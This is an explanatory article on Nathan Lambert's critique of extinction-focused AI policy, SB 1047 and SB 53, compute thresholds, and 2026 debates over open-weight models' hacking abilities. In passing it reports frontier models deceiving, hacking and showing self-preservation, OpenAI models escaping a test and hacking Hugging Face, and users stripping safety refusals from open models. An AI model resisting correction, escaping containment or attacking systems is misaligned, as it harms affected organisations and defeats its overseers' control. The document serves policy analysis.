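# Nathan Lambert's critique of AI policy based on extinction risk

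## Lambert, open models and the case for policy against extinction

Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher who trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and writes the newsletter Interconnects. He wants strong models that anyone can download and study, and he regularly criticizes AI policy based on the fear of human extinction. He thinks such policy rests on weak forecasts and harms open research. Some of the rules proposed to prevent catastrophe would also limit who may publish a model. Lambert does not dismiss AI risk in general, and he thinks AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, for instance, deserve serious debate.

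### Lambert's work and interests

Lambert worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes open models, and then at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, where he led post-training for the Olmo models. Post-training teaches a model that can already predict text to follow instructions, hold a conversation and reason. He is also writing a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. According to Interconnects, he is now executive director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit for the open science of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. He introduced it to readers on 2 October 2026, eleven days after Interconnects published the long version of testimony he had prepared for Congress on open models.

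Lambert has a stake in the outcome, because severe restrictions on open models would hurt his non-profit, his newsletter and the research that made his name. He discloses that he is a paid adviser to two AI companies, Arcee AI and Mercor, partly on open-source strategy, and says that he invests only in index funds. In *Open Language Models*, an October 2026 guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gave his reasons for building open models. He thinks that safety and long-term innovation need more openness, that the United States is losing its hold on the science by closing it off, and that sharing the benefits widely feels right. He also had a career reason, since he wasn't an AI insider when he started on language models and open work set him apart.

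Money probably isn't what keeps Lambert working on open models. He told listeners of Interconnects that the newsletter's bank account had been near zero for months, and that joining a lab or a well-paying startup would be much simpler. Someone who wanted only income would probably have done that. But a researcher can also have a non-financial interest, such as attachment to a decade's work.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

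A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In the Harvard lecture Lambert sorted models by what their developers release:

- An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models are examples.
- An **open-source model**, in Lambert's stricter use, comes with its training data and code as well, so that other researchers can replicate, modify or study it. Olmo is one.
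- A **closed model**, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, stays on its developer's computers. Outsiders send it requests and get answers back.

Some models fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which the company releases much but not all of the data. Licences also vary. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3, but a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. Lambert also uses terms more loosely when writing for general readers. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) uses "open source" for any technology that people share, build and distribute in public.

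The difference between open and closed models that matters for safety policy is what the developer can do after release. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block customers, fix faults or shut it down, and governments can order the developer to use these controls. Lambert and Xu were writing a week after US officials barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, an order Anthropic could carry out because every request passes through its own service.

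The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut it off once people have downloaded the weights. Each copy is complete and runs without any connection to the developer. Taking down the web page does not remove these copies, and nobody has to install a safer version. Users can also train their copy further, and some do this to strip out the refusals that the developer put in. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are out. In a reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rather than to Lambert, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that most of the defences proposed in Amodei's essay assume that bad actors do not have the weights.

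Lambert questions how much safer closed models are. In July 2026, he pointed out in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, while the company was still limiting it to a small private test. He grants that closed services should in principle be easier to secure, but says nobody has yet demonstrated this. He seems right about the present state of security, but a company can shut an intruder out of a closed model the next day, whereas nobody can recall an open model's files after publication.

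### The argument from irreversible loss

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The case for building policy around it starts with companies' efforts to make systems that plan, write software and do research better than people do. Nobody has a proven method for giving such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. A system with somewhat different goals would have a reason to resist correction, since it could not reach those goals if it were shut down, and a sufficiently capable one might succeed. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, thinks the early signs are already visible. His *Introducing LawZero* lists deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation among the behaviours of today's frontier models, and counts loss of human control among the dangers.

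danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, puts the worry in terms of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI, which improves the next version faster still. At some point in the loop nobody can contain the result. The remedy danielms wants is for governments to stop frontier development by law, since the companies will not restrain themselves.

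Governments usually learn to regulate a danger from failures, as when a bridge falls and engineers rewrite the code. But if a loss of control over AI is permanent, nobody can apply the lesson afterward, so the precautions have to come first, while the evidence is still thin. A pause that turns out to have been needless delays progress by some years, but governments can then end it.

Lambert would dispute that last step. He writes in the July essay that it is hard to "unwind new habits motivated by fear", and a licensing system for models could outlive the scare that produced it. That worry is reasonable, but the two kinds of permanence aren't equal, because a legislature can repeal a bad law, even if it seldom does.

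### The arithmetic of small probabilities

Defenders of precaution can argue from expected deaths even if catastrophe is unlikely. If *p* is the probability of extinction and *N* the number of people alive, the expected number of deaths is *p* × *N*. With *N* at 8 billion, a 1% chance comes to 80 million expected deaths, more than most estimates of the toll of the Second World War. A policy that removed a tenth of that risk, to pick a figure purely for illustration, would reduce expected deaths by 8 million.

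| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by removing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 800 |

The first two rows would justify very expensive precautions, but the last would not. Suppose the same policy also causes 10,000 deaths by delaying medical research or leaving hospitals with weaker defences against hackers. It would then save lives on balance only if the probability were above 1 in 80,000.

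So the phrase "even a small probability" obscures most of the disagreement, since one per cent and one in a million are both small but differ by a factor of ten thousand. There are no past cases to count, so estimates rest on arguments about how AI will develop, and they vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above one in ten, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, while Lambert thinks the chance is too low to be worth discussing. With estimates this far apart, two people who care equally about human life can apply the same formula and support opposite policies.

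Making *N* bigger makes the argument less sensitive to *p*. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living, and counting those people can give an enormous expected loss even if *p* is one in a million. Philosophers have long been uneasy about this move. If a large enough stake can outweigh any improbability, then anyone who describes a vast enough disaster can demand any sacrifice, and someone who describes a different vast disaster can demand the opposite. Most people who publicly defend AI regulation do not rely on this move. They say the probability is high enough to matter for people now alive.

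The other uncertain figure is the tenth, because a policy may remove less risk than its supporters hope, or add some. Lambert argues in a September 2026 essay in Interconnects that many organisations need open models to harden their computer systems and to adapt to new AI risks. If he is right, a ban on open models could make some disasters more likely, and the last column of the table would need a minus sign. The case for precaution also doesn't by itself support restricting open models in particular. danielms, who discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models, argues that stopping frontier development does not require banning them, because the current ones are too weak to improve themselves and the groups outside the frontier labs lack the computing power.

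### Effective altruism and its money

Much of the organised work on extinction risk developed around effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. A donor who uses the multiplication above to rank causes by expected lives saved per dollar will rank AI safety very high, provided that *p* isn't tiny and money can lower it. Many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for this reason.

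The movement's main grant-maker is Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its largest backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving also advises more than twenty other donors. Its grants have paid for research, advocacy and staff in government. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, reported that it had given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, California's 2024 AI bill. Open Philanthropy also funded the salaries of AI fellows who worked in congressional committees, the Department of Defense and the State Department.

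More recently, both sides have also begun spending money on elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it had gone a quarter without a new donation, and committees that favour AI safety had become major campaign funders. Some safety donors are not effective altruists, so these sums do not measure EA's spending.

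Critics have emphasized the funding. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, accuses effective altruists of using a network of committees, charities and research groups in a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written from inside the AI safety community, reports that some supporters of open models suspect effective altruists and safety advocates are behind the push for restrictions. It calls this a reasonable inference, because open-weight AI is outside anyone's central control.

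None of these accusations is Lambert's. A search found no direct statement by him about EA's funding of AI safety. One may exist among his more than 300 posts, but it does not appear in two essays where a reader might expect it. In Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, from July 2024, he objected to the bill's content and said that three of its best-known supporters reason well about some things but have blind spots on regulation. He did not mention who paid for the campaign. The September 2026 essay, on the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, doesn't mention effective altruism and rejects the idea that the publicity was a conspiracy.

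When Lambert does write about motives, he criticizes a company, Anthropic. In *6 months to live for open models* he says the campaign against distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's answers, is largely one of regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the established companies they were meant to restrain. He says Anthropic leads that campaign and would gain if the government banned its Chinese competitors. He adds that a safety culture is easy to accept "when many employees are on track for generational wealth", but says he does not blame the employees. His charge is about commercial advantage, and whether it is true does not depend on donations from effective altruists.

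### What a funding objection can show

A funder's motives do not refute an argument. Even if one foundation had paid for every paper on extinction risk, the probability of extinction would be the same, and a critic would still have to find the faulty step in the forecast. Lambert needs this rule as much as his opponents do, because without it they could dismiss his defence of open models because of his job.

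Funding does affect how much weight agreement deserves. Suppose five research groups each report a serious risk, and each report is twice as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. If the groups reached their views independently, the five reports together multiply the odds that the risk is real by 32. If four of the groups merely repeat the first, the odds only double. A shared funder doesn't prove repetition, but it is a reason to check for it, especially when a legislator is counting how many organisations have signed a letter.

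The funder's own history supports both sides. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 to work on a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Open Philanthropy wrote down its assumptions and published the research, so outsiders could criticise them, which is more than most donors allow. But it also chose the questions and the people who would answer them, and people who already found the hypotheses plausible were surely more likely to apply. Carlsmith then went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, the sort of move that Williams has in mind. Some groups have kept their distance from the funder for this reason, including METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and has mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's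 money to limit conflicts of interest.

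## California's SB 1047 and the regulation of models (2024)

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Lambert publicly opposed it in July, arguing that it regulated models when most rules should apply to the products built with them. Both houses passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because it never took effect, its results can't be measured, and most of the dispute is about what its wording would have meant for people who publish model weights.

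### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. This kind of cutoff is called a compute threshold. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who supported the bill, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that no model existing in the spring of 2024 exceeded the threshold.

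Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million, in addition to damages.

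Many of the bill's backers feared human extinction, but its text never mentions it. The critical harms it covered were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, crimes on that scale by a model acting with little supervision, and other harms of similar gravity. Lambert also takes attacks on infrastructure seriously, so his disagreement with the bill on that item was mainly about who should be held responsible for the harm.

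The bill changed considerably before it was final. An early version also covered any model with capabilities similar to those of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of training cost. Amendments replaced that clause with the $100 million condition, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this a big change that severely weakened the bill. Lambert was writing about the 3 July version, which already had both the compute and cost conditions, according to a summary by the law firm Foley (2024). That version still included a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes. The final version instead had a nine-member board, with a seat for the open-source community.

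According to a later post on Astral Codex Ten, the bill's supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and, after the legislature adopted its suggestions, Anthropic. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nancy Pelosi and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Lambert also thought size was a poor guide to danger, but Newsom's reason, taken at face value, is an argument for covering more models.

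### Models and systems

In the July essay on Interconnects, Lambert argued that developers should answer only for "known harms native to the model", and that other rules should apply to the systems that deploy it, meaning everything a company puts around a model to make a product. ChatGPT, for example, has a main model and many others around it. Lambert expected companies with such systems to stretch the definition of "a model" to meet the rules. People who work with open weights have only the model, which they fine-tune or run on their own machines, so they would have to build new tools and infrastructure to comply. Lambert also guessed that closed systems had caused most of the harm so far, and therefore thought it unfair for open developers to face the greater burden.

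He doesn't define "native". A model that produces sexual images of children on request presumably has a native harm, while one that writes a polite email that a fraudster then sends presumably doesn't. Most hard cases fall between these examples.

Others have made similar distinctions. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) attributes many of the bill's problems to its failure to distinguish releasing a model (making its weights and code available) from deploying it. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that duties should depend on what an actor actually knows and controls, and cites California's revision of its 2025 age-assurance law as an example. The law required operating system providers to collect users' ages, which volunteer-run Linux projects had no means of doing. Legislators then exempted anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets recipients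 copy, redistribute and modify it.

A rule about deployers works when the deployer is a business that a court can reach. Alexander gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model for paralegal work and takes responsibility for the result. He then asks what happens when al-Qaeda fine-tunes a model, since it is unlikely to comply with California regulations. He was responding to a charitable reading of Newsom's veto, not to Lambert, but Lambert's rule has the same gap. The decision to publish the weights is the last point when a law-abiding party has sole control of them. If responsibility follows control, it seems reasonable to require the developer to test the model at that point, even if it is not liable for what strangers do afterward.

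### Liability for modified versions

Lambert relays two criticisms of the bill's effect on open developers and calls the one about liability "the impactful one". A company that published the weights of a model above the threshold might be liable for what someone later did with a modified copy. This would make organisations even warier of releasing weights.

Under the final bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a developer with duties of their own. The bill's two main figures work out to one dollar per 10^18 operations. At that price, this much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million, and nearly all fine-tuners would have stayed below the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's guide to the bill, as quoted in a post on Societas, the original developer remained responsible for fine-tunes that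 cost less than $10 million.

The bill's wording is less clear than that. Read literally, its definition of a "covered model derivative" includes small fine-tunes only if they cost *more* than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap ones. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it wouldn't have freed the original developer from accounting for cheap fine-tunes anyway, because the safety protocol had to describe how the developer tested for later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Alexander also found an earlier version "kind of vague" on heavily retrained copies and wanted it clarified.

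Several provisions limited liability more than Lambert's summary suggests. Developers had a duty to take reasonable care, so a harm alone did not prove a violation. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count. But another clause, which Lambert doesn't mention, supports his case. It voided any contract that shifted liability under the bill to users in exchange for access, so an open-weight developer could not have used its licence to avoid liability.

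The burden would also have been heavier for open models in practice. Because users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, its developer would have had to show that the model was safe without them. That is easy for a weak model but may be impossible for one that can help build a weapon. Alexander accepted that companies would have to stop publishing such models unless someone invented safeguards that users couldn't remove. "Sounds . . . good?" he wrote. He was answering other critics, some time before Lambert's essay, but he conceded a point that Lambert's argument depends on, that the bill would stop releases at some level of capability. They disagree about whether that would be a loss, a question that became pressing in 2026 because of models' hacking skills.

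### Compliance costs and the shutdown duty

The other criticism Lambert relays is that only large companies can afford to comply. This is weak against the version of the bill he was reading, because a developer that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford auditors. Lambert himself calls the addition of the dollar figure "much more reasonable". Alexander guessed, without measurements, that safety testing would probably cost less than 1% as much as training. He also noted that all the big companies except Meta already did similar tests. From 2027, officials could have changed the number of operations in the threshold but not removed the $100 million condition, so cheaper models would have stayed exempt.

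Small developers could still have suffered indirectly, because they build on weights that large companies give away. If the bill had made Meta hesitate to release the next Llama model, university groups would have been affected. Alexander offered to bet that Meta would keep publishing weights in the near term if the bill passed, but the bet can't be settled because the bill was vetoed.

The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li made the best-known objection on behalf of open models, which Lambert's essay does not mention. She argued, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounts, that developers would not build on models that could be switched off under the "full shutdown" requirement. The final text limits that duty to models and copies "controlled by" the developer, which excludes weights that other people have downloaded. In his guide, Mowshowitz replies to open-model advocates in general that they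 "have that backwards", since a developer with no control over a copy has no duty to shut it down. He is right about developers, but the bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer who used enough capacity to train a covered model, and that could have included someone working with downloaded weights.

### Compute thresholds since 2024

Lambert's argument against computing thresholds has held up best. He writes that if a rule limits the computing power he can use for training, he will use more for inference (when the model answers), train several specialised models and connect them, or find more efficient training methods. He adds that the computing power used in training is hard to measure, because data centres run far below their theoretical capacity, and that distillation was already making leading models smaller.

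In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided evidence for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

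Anthropic was not evading SB 1047, which had failed two years earlier. Better methods reduced the computing needed without any legal pressure, so the disclosure supports Lambert's conclusion more than his prediction of evasion. California's officials also could not have fixed the problem by lowering the bill's threshold for operations. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, a run below 10^26 costs less than $100 million, and the bill's dollar condition would still have excluded it.

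The early version of the bill would probably have covered these models, because they can surely do more than a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 could. But a capability clause also burdens people like Lambert. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a capability that once cost $100 million to train costs $10 million, and the rule begins to cover non-profits and university consortia. Once small developers can afford to train a model with a dangerous capability, a legislature can't regulate every such model without regulating some small developers. Alexander also granted that the clause relied on unnamed benchmarks.

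Kaplan's disclosure counts against using the number of operations in a single training run as the trigger for regulation. It doesn't directly affect rules that apply when a model fails a safety test or when a company's revenue exceeds a threshold. The objection also doesn't carry over to limits on a company's total computing, since Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Participants in the LessWrong discussion are more pessimistic about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough.

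Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains it to write code and solve science problems, so a limit on loss alone would miss some of the skills that worry people most.

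### What Lambert would regulate instead

Lambert ended the July essay with his own list, which builds on one by the AI researcher Andrew Ng:

- **Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.** He wants major investment against both, with measures aimed at models, training data and the social media sites that spread the images.
- **Provenance.** He would watermark human content, because there will be too much AI content to mark reliably.
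- **Privacy.** Companies would have to store personal data safely and delete it on request, before careless models turn into search engines for it.
- **Access for researchers.** Public investment would give researchers dependable access to the leading models, and the laboratories would not choose who gets it.

A reader commented that several of these seem impossible to enforce on someone who has the weights, and asked whether Lambert meant to hold only end users responsible. The objection is fair for deepfakes, since users can remove any block built into a downloaded image model, leaving police and websites to deal with the result. It is partly right about privacy. A developer can clean the training data before release, but cannot delete a person's information from copies of the model that others already hold. The objection does not apply to provenance, because a camera maker or a newspaper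 can sign its own pictures without involving any model. Nor does it apply to researchers' access, which open weights make easier.

A bigger problem is that the list hardly addresses the harms SB 1047 was about. Better access might help researchers discover that a model can attack a power grid, but nothing on the list requires anyone to act on that discovery.

### SB 53, the law that passed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener used its recommendations to turn another bill, SB 53, into a transparency rule for the largest AI companies, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Under the law, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits this approach with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and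 Illinois. According to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), the bill lost safety and liability provisions before becoming law. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Two searches found no comment by Lambert on SB 53. Based on his 2024 essay, it should trouble him less than SB 1047 did. It drops the liability that he thought would deter releases, but it still classifies models by a number he considers a poor measure.

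SB 53 faced its first hard case in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, Lambert's former employer. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. SB 1047 might have required a report, because its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. But the duty applied only to covered models, so the outcome would have depended on whether the models involved had been trained using more than 10^26 operations.

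## Claude Mythos and the calls to restrict open-weight models (2026)

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Two days later Lambert published a reply to people who saw Mythos as a reason to restrict open-weight models. Opponents of SB 1047 had been able to call the catastrophes that the bill was meant to prevent hypothetical. Because Mythos already existed, the new argument was about how soon anyone could download a similar model and how much damage would follow.

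### Why Mythos caused alarm

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, according to Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) from start to finish on its own. Through Project Glasswing, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

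This gave defenders a head start, which led to the worry about open weights. Other developers would probably match Mythos, and if one of them published its model's weights, attackers could remove the refusals and nobody could withdraw the copies. Lambert summarises the fear as one that digital infrastructure won't be ready in time.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he later collected examples of the language he objected to. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". In these passages, Wiblin and Anthropic predict harm but do not call for a ban on open models. Lambert still thinks the passages shaped the federal government's view of Mythos as a cyber weapon.

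### Earlier alarms

In his April reply on Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert pointed out that people had also called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and both waves of concern passed. Many had expected disinformation to make open release unacceptable, but he said it turned out to have other bottlenecks.

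Two false alarms are weak evidence about a third. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a chance from very few cases, adds one real alarm and one false alarm to the record. After two false alarms, it gives a 1 in 4 chance that the next is real. Lambert's essay also contains a real alarm. He says image generators are well past their first red line because people use open-weight ones to make sexual deepfakes of others without consent. Counting that raises the estimate to 2 in 5. These estimates aren't forecasts, and they treat all the alarms as alike even though Mythos is far more capable than GPT-2. Lambert accepts this difference, calling the Mythos case "more nuanced" because the weakness of computer systems is far more tangible than the risks people feared from GPT-4.

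The record counts against those who raised the earlier alarms. Mowshowitz, who thinks sufficiently advanced open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, conceded in July that the level at which they become dangerous "has proven higher than I expected".

### What an attacker would need

Lambert's second argument was that an attacker who downloads the weights also needs a harness, the software that lets a model use tools, and enough computing power to run everything. Outside estimates put the leading models of the time at 3 to 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Lambert guessed that Mythos was about twice as big and assumed 8 trillion for his calculations. Running a model of that size would take on the order of 100 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and cost something like $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to treat these estimates as fact.

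The chip count is plausible. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 8,000 gigabytes, which would take 100 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Running the model for 30 days would cost $300,000. Lambert concluded that a published Mythos would strengthen the best attackers but "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager".

Lambert's estimate now looks too high, because attackers didn't need a model that large. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model built on a base of about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, as Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. By the arithmetic above, the model's weights fit on nine H100s, which would cost about $900 a day or $27,000 a month. A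 real deployment needs some spare memory, so it would cost more, but probably still far less than Lambert estimated.

Attackers can also pay by the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the June predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lambert's $300,000 a month would buy about 6,500 attempts at the higher price. Hosting companies could monitor and block such customers, but some sell access to models whose refusals they have removed. Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand discussed two of these services in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026). The harness doesn't look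 like much of an obstacle either, since AISI got its results without tuning its setup to the open models.

Cost never limited states or rich criminal groups. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, November 2026) reported that the FBI held North Korea responsible. Whatever tools the thieves used, that sum would cover Lambert's figure of $300,000 a month for 1,750 years.

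A better defence of Lambert's conclusion is that the richest attackers gain the least. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional means. If so, the attackers to worry about are those in the middle, whom a cheap open-weight model helps most, such as a criminal gang that can afford $27,000 but can't hire people who write exploits. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe also expects fine-tuned open models to run long confidence frauds, which require no exploits, with little human supervision.

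### How long the gap lasts

Lambert called it "a total blessing" that open models match a closed laboratory's capabilities only after 6 to 18 months. Defenders can use that time to repair software. He also expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, though he was much less sure about coding and cybersecurity.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since measured the gap in hacking skill between open-weight and closed models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with earlier closed ones. The research group Epoch AI combined several cyber tests into one index and applied it to GLM-5.3, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

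| Evaluator | Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases of January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber skills | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
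| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gaps run from 4 to 10 months, so they overlap only the lower part of Lambert's range and fall well short of 18 months. However, Lambert counts from when a capability exists inside a closed laboratory, while the testers count from public releases, so his figure should be somewhat longer. AISI's 2025 results also suggest that the gap in hacking skill narrowed over the following year.

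Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, looked well behind the leading models in the tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this shows little more than an ability to attack small, badly protected companies.

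A month later, and less than five months after Mythos was announced, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. Epoch's index places it further behind Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai let the model practise cyber tasks during training, which may partly explain the difference by making it unusually strong at exploits. It did less well on multi-stage attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), though this was still the firm's best result for an open model.

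Lambert's own method, which he explained in *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) in December, is to take an open model's score on a general index and check how long ago the closed model it has just overtaken was released. This works for general ability but can mislead about hacking, as the two CAISI rows in the table show. General scores can also be hard to interpret. On the October podcast, Lambert noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one well-known index, a result he called "totally crazy", while trailing it by about 20 points on a science benchmark. In September he had debated the gap, and whether open or closed models are safer, with JS Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). He concluded that both of them remain very uncertain about where AI is heading.

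### The cyber red line

The April essay contains a concession that Lambert's critics could easily miss. He sees a chance that cyber abuse is a red line, and that publishing the weights of a text model above some level of capability becomes "morally grey". He thought it too soon to stop progress in open models on that ground, and he wanted researchers to look into three matters first:

- whether open models really keep up with closed ones in hacking, or only in other kinds of coding;
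- how much Mythos and Project Glasswing change real-world security, as judged by someone other than Anthropic;
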